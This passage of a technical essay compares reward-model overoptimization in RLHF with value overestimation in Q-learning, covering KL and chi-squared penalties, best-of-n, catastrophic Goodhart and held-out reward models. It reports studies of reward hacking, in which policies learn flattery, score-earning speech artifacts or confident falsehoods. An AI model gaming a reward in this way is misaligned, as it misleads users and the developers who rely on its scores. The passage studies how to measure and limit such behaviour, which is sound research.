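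True value falls only if g·e is below −|g|². For that to happen, the error's gradient e must have a component opposite to the true value's gradient g that is larger than |g|. The argument therefore implies overstatement but not a decline in true value.

To see whether the overestimation occurs in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million time steps on Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged and a two-legged simulated robot. During training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the true value. They estimated the true value by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the agent's stored experience, and averaging the discounted rewards. The critic clearly overestimated in both tasks. Their proposed remedy, clipped double Q-learning, greatly reduced the gap.

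The experiment shows that overestimation does not require an exact maximum, but it doesn't isolate how much of the gap comes from following the critic's gradient, because DDPG's critic also learns from bootstrapped targets. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes overestimation in methods of this kind to uncertainty in those targets, and a frozen reward model has no bootstrapped targets.

### The same argument with a reward model

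Now let the reward model take the critic's place, so that Q̂ becomes the policy's average proxy reward and Q its average true reward.

The first step still holds if the update follows the gradient of the average proxy reward. PPO estimates this gradient from a batch of samples, so a single update can point in a different direction, and the inequality holds only approximately. PPO also limits, or clips, how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning, so PPO's updates in RLHF are close to those of a plain policy gradient.

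The argument still holds with a KL penalty. If we subtract the same penalty from the proxy reward and the true reward, both inequalities hold for the penalized rewards, and the penalty cancels in their difference.

The second step becomes simpler because the true reward of a finished response is the same whichever policy wrote it. In DDPG, an action's true value depends on what the policy does afterwards, so it changes as the policy changes.

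The assumption needs restating because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. It can be stated in terms of gains instead: moving from the current policy to π_true must raise the reward model's score by at least as much as it raises the true reward. This could easily fail, because a reward model trained on limited data may not capture some of what makes responses better.

Suppose the reward model captures only 80% of the true improvement and also has an error slope h at right angles to g. Then e = −0.2g + h, and the overstatement is α(|h|² − 0.16|g|²). The proxy overstates the gain whenever h is more than 0.4 times as steep as g, so the assumption is sufficient for overstatement but not necessary. If the reward model's slope were a posterior mean, like Smith and Winkler's shrunken estimates, it would miss just enough of the true improvement to make the average overstatement zero. Standard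 reward-model training is not designed to produce such a slope.

Overestimation also grows differently. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that a small bias would accumulate over many updates and that poor actions with high estimates would reinforce themselves. With a frozen reward model, overrated responses still reinforce themselves, but the errors do not accumulate.

### Following slopes and scoring samples

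Errors affect the policy differently in DDPG and PPO. DDPG's update multiplies the rate at which the critic's value changes with the action by the rate at which the action changes with the actor's parameters. A false slope in the critic therefore moves the actor immediately, even towards actions the agent has never tried.

REINFORCE averages

(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

over sampled responses, where b is a baseline such as the average reward. The reward model supplies only the number r(x, y). The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) comes from the policy and shows how to make this response more likely. PPO also uses only the scores of sampled responses, though its value network can add errors of its own. If the reward model would overrate a response that the policy never samples, that error has no influence on training.

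Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value network, also limits the influence of any single error. As *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses score 0, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65 whether it scores 4 or 40.

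Some developers train policies on the reward model's gradient. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) traced the gradient of the score back through Stable Diffusion's image-generation process. This raised scores from an aesthetic rating model more than 200 times faster than earlier policy-gradient training had. The images improved at first but eventually collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. They also used the method to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool another network.

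Text and speech tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly, but a smooth approximation to sampling makes a similar method possible. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined a speech model trained this way to sound more emotional. The model learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants that earned high scores. Twenty listeners rated it 3.65 out of 5 for expressiveness, up from 3.52 after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.61 for naturalness, down from 3.72. The margins of error for naturalness overlap, so that drop may be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues made the reward model more robust and again trained on its gradient, expressiveness rose to 3.78 and naturalness to 3.81.

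These studies show that following a reward model's gradient can reach high scores quickly and exploit the model's flaws, but not that it does more damage than a policy gradient at the same score.

### Common flaws and rare ones

Because PPO has to sample an error before it can reinforce it, the frequency of a flaw matters a great deal. Suppose a reward model overrates two flaws by the same amount. One appears in 1% of the policy's responses and the other in one response per million. Gao and colleagues list a batch size of 256 for PPO, which gives these figures if the policy doesn't change:

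| | Flaw with probability 10⁻² | Flaw with probability 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per batch | 2.56 | 0.000256 |
| Chance that a batch contains it | 92% | 0.026% |
| Average wait for its first appearance | About 1 batch | About 3,900 batches |
| Chance that it appears within 1,000 batches | Almost 100% | 23% |

Sampling the rare flaw once is not enough to make it common. In a simple model, the policy has a single adjustable number z, the log-odds of producing the flaw. If the flaw has probability p and the reward model overrates it by Δ, the average proxy reward rises with z at a rate of

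Δp(1 − p)

The push towards a flaw is therefore roughly proportional to how often the flaw already occurs. Larger batches make the estimate of this push less noisy but don't change its average. If the step size times Δ is 1 and each update equals its average, the common flaw takes about 110 batches to rise from 1% to half of all responses, while the rare flaw would take about a million to reach half.

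If the critic's value sloped upwards from the current action towards the rare flaw, a DDPG-style actor would start moving there at the first update. But the gradient depends only on the critic's values near the current action, so DDPG could also miss an error that forms an isolated spike.

Flaws in a language model are linked, unlike those in this simple model, because training one kind of response changes the probability of similar ones. Suppose 1% of responses contain flattery and one in 10,000 of those is extremely flattering, so extreme flattery starts at one response per million. If training makes every response flattering without changing that proportion, extreme flattery appears in one response per 10,000, or about once every 39 batches. An error that was initially too rare to matter can become frequent enough to matter because the policy first learned a milder version of it.

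### Selecting once and selecting repeatedly

Best-of-n always samples from the reference policy, so it would need about a million samples to have a good chance of finding a flaw that the reference policy produces with probability 10⁻⁶. Policy-gradient training samples from the policy as updated so far.

If a policy learns to reproduce its own best-of-4 responses exactly and then repeats the process, the second round selects the best of four responses that were each already the best of four, which makes it the best of 16. Because every round uses the same frozen scores, ten rounds are equivalent to a single best-of-n selection with n = 4¹⁰, or about a million, and a KL divergence of 12.9 nats from the initial policy. In Q-learning, by contrast, each successive maximum can add a new upward bias to the estimates.

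PPO does not learn its best-of-4 responses exactly, so whether it behaves like best-of-n has to be tested. Gao and colleagues expected that the two might overoptimize in very different ways. They ran PPO without a KL penalty and compared the results with best-of-n, first by KL divergence and then by proxy reward.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with log n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

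Part of the explanation may be that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. If it went from using British spelling in 1% of responses to all of them, the KL divergence would be log 100, or 4.6 nats, even if spelling affected neither reward model's score. Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to the score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work in which best-of-n often achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

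The two curves look similar when plotted against proxy reward, although PPO's peaks higher. At first, PPO also needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. This is a visual comparison from one experimental setting, and Gao and colleagues do not explain why PPO peaked higher.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward for image generators, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking at comparable rewards.

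The lack of an argmax is a weak objection to the analogy with value overestimation. The size of the increase in proxy reward seems to predict overoptimization better than whether the increase came from one selection or thousands of small updates. The method still affects how high the true reward peaks, and repeated updates can reach responses that best-of-n would almost never sample.

### Whether larger policies find more errors

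In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the larger of two policies reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one and did not overoptimize more. This held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy's divergence was also lower after the same number of training steps. If training works by searching for a reward model's errors, one might have expected the larger, more capable policy to find them sooner.

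Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may model the human demonstrations more accurately, and that optimization then reweights what the policy already produces. This would fit the sampling argument, because two policies that produce similar responses would encounter similar errors. But they tested only two sizes, and later results are mixed.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters against 4-billion-parameter judges. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating at around step 460, near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak. When the judge answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, but without the same pattern of earlier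 peaks. They suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their data do not establish the cause.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports contrary evidence for methods that train directly on preferences, where smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

These findings don't directly contradict each other. Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence under PPO, while Raychev and colleagues located it by training step under online DPO. A larger policy could peak after fewer steps because it changes faster, yet still peak at the same KL divergence.

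## What KL regularization and the pretrained starting point change

A Q-learning agent can switch to an action as soon as that action has the highest estimated value, however rarely the agent took it before. Under a KL penalty, a response that was rare under the reference policy stays rare unless its score is high enough to offset the penalty for making it more likely. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of divergence, and the pretrained model determines how many nats it takes to make a response likely.

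### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective J(π) is the average of

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

over responses y sampled from π. To find the policy that maximizes it, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

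J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward model, and π\* as the posterior. A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, so part of the case for the penalty does not depend on errors in the reward.

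This update differs from Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse, which uses a prior over how good each option is likely to be to shrink estimates that look too good. The prior in RLHF describes which responses the model is likely to give, and the update uses every score without correcting it.

### Why the penalty leaves the share of error unchanged

Suppose again that a response's score is its true value x plus an independent error z, both normally distributed with means of zero. True values have variance σ² and errors have variance τ². The weight that the best policy gives a response splits into two factors:

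exp((x + z)/β) = exp(x/β) · exp(z/β)

Multiplying a normal density with variance v by exp(x/β) and rescaling it moves its mean up by v/β and leaves its variance as it was. The penalized policy therefore changes the averages as follows:

rise in true value = σ²/β

overstatement = τ²/β

rise in score = (σ² + τ²)/β

At a given β, the error does not reduce the true gain at all, since σ²/β is also what a perfect reward model would achieve. But the error makes the policy move further from the reference policy. Shifting a normal distribution with variance σ² + τ² by (σ² + τ²)/β costs (σ² + τ²)/(2β²) nats. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the same results become

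rise in score = √2 · d · √(σ² + τ²)

rise in true value = √2 · σ² · d / √(σ² + τ²)

overstatement = √2 · τ² · d / √(σ² + τ²)

When both variances are 1, this gives:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in score | Rise in true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Half of the apparent gain is error in every row. A stronger penalty reduces this error, but it reduces the real improvement by the same proportion.

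The penalty can still correct for noise in one sense, because dividing β by b = σ²/(σ² + τ²) has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying every score by b. In the table's example, the right correction is to double β, but the developer has to know b to work that out.

In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, reward grew roughly in proportion to d during RLHF. Korbak and colleagues say the Bayesian view does not yet explain why. The normal model reproduces this relationship but, as with best-of-n, does not predict a fall in gold reward.

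### Large errors at a small divergence

Normally distributed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, for example as 1/t³.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true rewards are light-tailed, however, a policy that close to the reference can gain almost no true reward. When both conditions hold, proxy reward can grow without limit while true reward stays about where it was, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

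Their proof takes all responses that score above t and raises their combined probability from p(t) to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by about c or more, since each of these responses scores at least t. The cost is roughly

(c/t) · log [(c/t) / p(t)]

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, log(1/p(t)) grows as fast as t, so the penalty does not shrink.

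| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | p(t) = 1/t³ | p(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | Score rises by 15 for 0.15 nats | Score rises by 10 for 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | Score rises by 15 for 0.0003 nats | Score rises by 10 for 10 nats |

If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the limit σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues means that a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise average true value by at most about 0.024, while the average score rises by 15.

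The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds, and note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

They also proved a favourable result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The split into two factors shows why: the policy favours high true values exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. (This requires tails thin enough for Z to stay finite at every β, as normal tails are.)

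The same contrast appears if a developer uses no KL penalty and instead rejects every response that scores below a threshold. A very high score must come from a very good response, a very large error or a mixture of both. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has much thinner tails, a very large error is the most likely explanation, and the average true value of accepted responses falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. If the errors' tails are thin enough, that average grows without limit instead.

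### Light tails are not enough

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored the chat model's texts and 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked light-tailed. Starling's scores also looked light-tailed for the chat model's texts, but were ambiguous for random tokens. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they do not prove it.

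That leaves the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on true value, and they give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. True values are normal with a variance of 1. Responses with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Only a response of middling quality can then plausibly reach a very high score. As the threshold rises, average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among middling responses the better ones need a smaller error to pass.)

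A KL penalty does not remove this problem. In the earlier example with unusual responses, 1% of responses had a true value of −2 and much larger errors than the rest. Weighting the responses by exp(score/β) gives:

| β | Average score | Share of unusual responses | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 26% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 99.9% | −2.0 |

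With a KL penalty, average true value peaks at about 0.8, compared with about 2.1 for best-of-n. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model, whatever its score, while the KL penalty's exponential weighting has no such limit. At β = 1, a response with a score of 10 gets 22,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0. This calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy and that extreme scores exist, so it exaggerates the danger for a reward model with a narrow range of scores.

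### What the pretrained model rules out

Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring text shows how far a policy can have to diverge from a pretrained model to produce nonsense. The highest-scoring string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so a policy that always produced it would have a divergence of about 1,340 nats from that model. A policy that produced it only 1% of the time would still have a divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. If scores are normally distributed, a different policy with the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

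The formula for π\* supports the same conclusion. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 2 points multiplies the string's odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million, but its probability would still be around e^(−1,320).

A Q-learner usually starts from zeros or random weights, with no preference for sensible behaviour. A text policy with no such preference could build strings of 133 tokens, the length used in the search, by choosing each token uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. Every string, including every good answer, would then have a log probability of about −1,380. With this policy as the prior and β = 0.1, the bizarre string would become 500 million times as likely as an ordinary answer that scores 2 points less. The pretrained prior helps because it makes nonsense far less likely than good answers.

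The prior protects much less against flaws that already occur in ordinary text. Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 1% of its responses, and the reward model overrates flattery by one point. If flattering responses are otherwise like the rest, their share under the best policy is 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Even a policy that flatters the user every time can have a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the reference policy.

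Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person cannot rule out simple behaviours in unfamiliar situations. A policy can therefore adopt these behaviours with only a small KL penalty, even if the person never would.

Offline reinforcement learning also keeps policies near a reference, the behaviour that produced the recorded data, because value estimates are more accurate there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that this resemblance is superficial, because offline learners lack data on some actions, whereas reward hacking arises because the reward itself is wrong. A learned reward model can have both problems. Staying close to the reference policy helps with errors on responses unlike those the labelers compared, but it does not correct a bias the reward model learned from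 the labelers' choices.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training policies with several values of β. Whatever the value of β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point in KL divergence. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have worked as well.

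The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, the penalized policies must therefore have differed from the unpenalized ones. In the normal model, part of any extra score at the same divergence is real improvement. Gao and colleagues measured no improvement in gold reward, so the extra score seems to have been almost entirely error. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they left it out of their other PPO experiments.

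They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. PPO also implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point. They do not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

Early stopping can still help. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it to 16.81. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because the unpenalized runs may have produced a better policy before they got worse. But a developer needs some measure of true quality to choose the stopping point, or the value of β that has the same effect.

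### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y sampled from π, minus 1

If a policy keeps only responses that together had a probability of one tenth, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 9. For a probability of one hundredth, they are 4.6 nats and 99.

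This divergence limits how much a reward model's errors can matter. Let e(y) be the error on response y. An average over the new policy equals an average over the reference policy with each response weighted by π/π_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average of |e| under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(average of e² under π_ref)

If the typical (root-mean-square) error under the reference policy is 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 9, the overstatement is at most 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. KL divergence provides no such limit for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier table for p(t) = 1/t³, raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but increases the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million.

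Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this property to design a training method in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as before. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11.

They illustrate the difference with four actions. One safe action has a true reward of 0.5 and a probability of 50% under the reference policy. Two rare actions have a probability of 5% each, and one of them has a true reward of 1 while the other has 0. The fourth action is common and worth 0. Ten comparisons contain 20 sampled actions, so there is a 12% chance that neither rare action appears. The data then cannot reveal which rare action is good, and the reward model may choose the wrong one. For that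 case, the formulas give:

| | Reference policy | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | KL plus chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe action | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Probability of the overrated action | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Using the same β understates how well the KL penalty can perform. With β at about 0.55, the KL penalty alone gives an average true reward of about 0.34. Huang and colleagues show that the gap widens as the rare actions become rarer, until no choice of β makes the KL penalty competitive.

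The example with unusual responses is less favourable to the KL penalty. A pure chi-squared penalty gives each response a weight that grows linearly with its score above a cut-off. Average true value peaks at about 1.95 under this penalty, compared with 0.8 under the KL penalty. It still falls if the chi-squared penalty is too weak, because the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, most of which are unusual.

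### Chi-squared penalties in experiments

Huang and colleagues built their penalty into DPO. In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. It does this by solving the formula for π\* for the reward. The unknown Z cancels when two responses are compared, so the difference in their rewards is β times the difference in their log probability ratios. DPO therefore already includes a KL penalty, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that Gao's PPO formula also describes how win rates change with KL divergence in DPO and similar methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

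The team trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, then used GPT-4o to measure how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

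The two methods performed about equally well at their best settings, but the chi-squared version degraded much less when the penalty was weak or training was long. It also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from stronger regularization overall.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF with a separate reward model. The best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. This difference is too small to settle which is better, given five runs per setting and a standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs.

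They also proved a lower bound on true improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each improvement in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has improved true reward. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy improvement of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, true reward must have risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. The bound does not assume that errors are independent or normal, but it can greatly understate the improvement. In the normal model with equal variances, it guarantees an improvement only up to about 0.6 nats of KL divergence, although true reward keeps rising beyond that.

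### When actions affect later states

In tasks with many steps, the theorem uses the divergence between **occupancy measures**. A policy's occupancy measure describes how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. A penalty on actions alone can stay small even when the policy reaches very different states, because small changes in each action can add up.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy in its actions by giving only slightly less insulin each time, yet the patient's glucose level can still move far outside the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty produced a policy with −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference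 policy, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6.

Occupancy and action penalties are equivalent in single-turn RLHF, where the response is one action and the user supplies the prompt. They can differ for language-model agents. Like Q-learners, these agents can steer towards situations that look better than they are.

### Clipping the penalty

Developers usually estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses. A few responses with extreme probability ratios can make this estimate very noisy, so some developers clip the log ratio to between −c and c. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) divide the gap between a policy's measured objective and its true one into noise from limited sampling, errors in the reward model, and the mismatch that clipping creates. They limit the reward model's contribution using the Cauchy–Schwarz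 bound above.

A smaller c reduces sampling noise. For rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound on this noise is proportional to 1 + 2βc and shrinks as the developer samples more prompts and responses. More samples do not reduce the mismatch from clipping, because clipping the penalty changes the objective.

Clipping also weakens the penalty where the pretrained prior gives the most protection. With β = 0.1 and no clipping, always producing the bizarre string found by Kwa and colleagues would incur a penalty of 134 points. Clipping at c = 10 would reduce the penalty to 1 point, less than the string gains in score. But PPO starting from a pretrained model is extremely unlikely ever to sample the string.

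## Whether separating selection from evaluation carries over

The reward model's score tends to be too high for the responses that training favours, so a developer cannot rely on it to measure true quality. In Q-learning, the highest estimated action value also tends to be too high, and the best-known remedy is to choose the action with one estimator and estimate its value with another.

### How Double Q-learning removes the bias

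In van Hasselt's Double Q-learning, the agent keeps two sets of action values, Q_A and Q_B. After each step, it picks one of them at random to update. If it picks Q_A, it calculates

a\* = the action with the highest Q_A(s', a)

target = r + γ Q_B(s', a\*)

When double Q-learning updates Q_B, the two sets of values swap roles. Ordinary Q-learning uses a target of the same form, but with a single set of values for both selecting the action and evaluating it.

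Each experience updates only one set, so a lucky reward that raises an action's value in Q_A does not also raise it in Q_B. Suppose that three actions are all worth 0, and that the errors in both sets are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest value in Q_A then averages 0.85. If Q_A contains the values 1.2, −0.4 and 0.1, the agent selects the first action. Q_B's errors did not affect this choice, so the action's value in Q_B still averages 0, which is correct.

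When the actions really differ, the second estimate can be too low in one sense. With two actions worth 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the agent selects the better action 76% of the time. The averages are:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Highest value in Q_A | 1.20 |
| Value of the selected action in Q_B | 0.76 |
| True value of the selected action | 0.76 |
| True value of the best action | 1.00 |

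Van Hasselt proved that whenever the two estimates are independent and unbiased, Q_B's estimate for the selected action equals that action's true value on average. It therefore underestimates the best action's value, on average, if the agent might select a worse action.

A roulette experiment shows how much the change can matter once errors build up. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 updates of every action with γ = 0.95, Q-learning estimated the value of each bet at more than $22. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and did not noticeably underestimate them.

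### A fairer value for the same response

In the earlier example with two moves, a less biased value estimate improves the agent's decision because the estimate is used as the training target for the move that precedes it. Taking the maximum over ten noisy estimates raised the worse move's target to about 10.2, above the better move's 9.9. With Double Q-learning, the worse move's target averages 0.99 × 9.5, or about 9.4, so an agent that learns these averages makes the better move.

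Best-of-n has no earlier decision that a better value estimate could correct. In the example where true values and errors both have a variance of 1, the winner of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 1.25. A second reward model with independent errors of the same size would score the winner at 1.25 on average. The developer would learn that half of the apparent gain is error, but the user would receive the same response.

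A developer could let the second model influence the choice, such as by picking the response with the highest average of the two scores. In this example, the winner's true value would rise from 1.25 to 1.44. But its average score would be 2.16, so the overstatement would return and no independent model would be left to measure it. PPO presents the same dilemma. Training also starts to favour responses that the second model overrates if that model's scores enter the reward, but otherwise the policy learns what it would have learned without the second model.

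### Finding the point where quality falls

The developer can use the second model to decide when to stop. In the earlier example with unusual responses, the winner's true value peaked near n = 200 and then fell, while its score from the first model kept rising. If the second model makes errors of the same sizes, independently of the first, the average score it gives to the first model's winners equals their average true value, so that average also peaks near n = 200 and then falls.

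The second model is no better than the first at judging any single response, and using it alone for best-of-n would produce the same decline. Its average score shows the peak because its errors cancel over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error at n = 1,000 is about 0.09, small enough to detect the drop from 2.0 at n = 100 to 1.6.

Choosing a stopping point by the second model's score also selects on noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse still applies, though on a smaller scale. If a developer compared ten equally good checkpoints whose average scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest-scoring one would look too good by 1.54 × 0.09, or about 0.14, on average. The effect is mild because there are only ten checkpoints to choose from.

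Results from Eisenstein and colleagues show how a developer could use a second reward model to set the KL penalty. They trained summarization policies against small reward models with 220 million parameters and scored their summaries with a much larger reward model. As they lowered the penalty coefficient β from 0.5 to 0.1, the larger model's average score rose from −0.97 to −0.40, but at β = 0.01 it dropped to −1.78. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the score kept rising and reached 1.73 at β = 0.01. The right penalty therefore depended on the reward model used in training.

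*EvalStop* (2026) automates such decisions for platforms that run many training jobs at once. It stops an RLHF run when scores on separate evaluations suggest overoptimization. In simulations that mixed healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of its detections were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Two simpler rules that didn't use those scores either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many bad ones. *EvalStop* had not yet been validated on records of real training, so whether these figures carry over depends on how realistic the simulated runs were.

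### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) provide the closest counterpart to Double Q-learning's divided experience in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, then trained policies against the "train" model and scored them with the "test" model. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to check how size mattered.

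The two scores agreed closely at first. In the highlighted run, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and the train model gave the higher average from then on. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF becomes less robust at higher scores and that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually performed poorly according to the largest one.

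This experiment is good evidence of overstatement, since the reward model used for training gave the policy higher scores than a similar model that had no influence on the policy. It is weaker evidence that quality fell, because according to Eisenstein and colleagues, training raised the scores from both models, which diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may fail in correlated ways. Errors in the human comparisons could be one cause. The team did not expect the crowdworkers who made these comparisons to check many facts, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Such choices would appear in both halves of the data, so both reward models could learn to reward the same falsehoods. In one test about the US Electoral College, the reward models scored a confident answer with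 subtle errors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Researchers had written the confident answer themselves, and its unfamiliar style may have contributed to the failure. But if a policy learned to write such answers, the train and test scores could rise together.

### How shared pretraining hides part of the gap

The gap between two reward models' scores measures the whole overstatement only if their errors are independent. Suppose that the errors are normal, equally large and have a correlation of ρ. The second model's error on a response is then ρ times the first model's error, plus an independent part that averages zero. Selection by the first model therefore leaves the second overstating the winner by ρ times as much:

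gap between the scores = (1 − ρ) × first model's overstatement

In the best-of-16 example, the first model overstates the winner's value by 1.25. If ρ is 0.5, the second model scores the winner at about 1.88 instead of 1.25, so the visible gap between the two models' scores is only 0.63.

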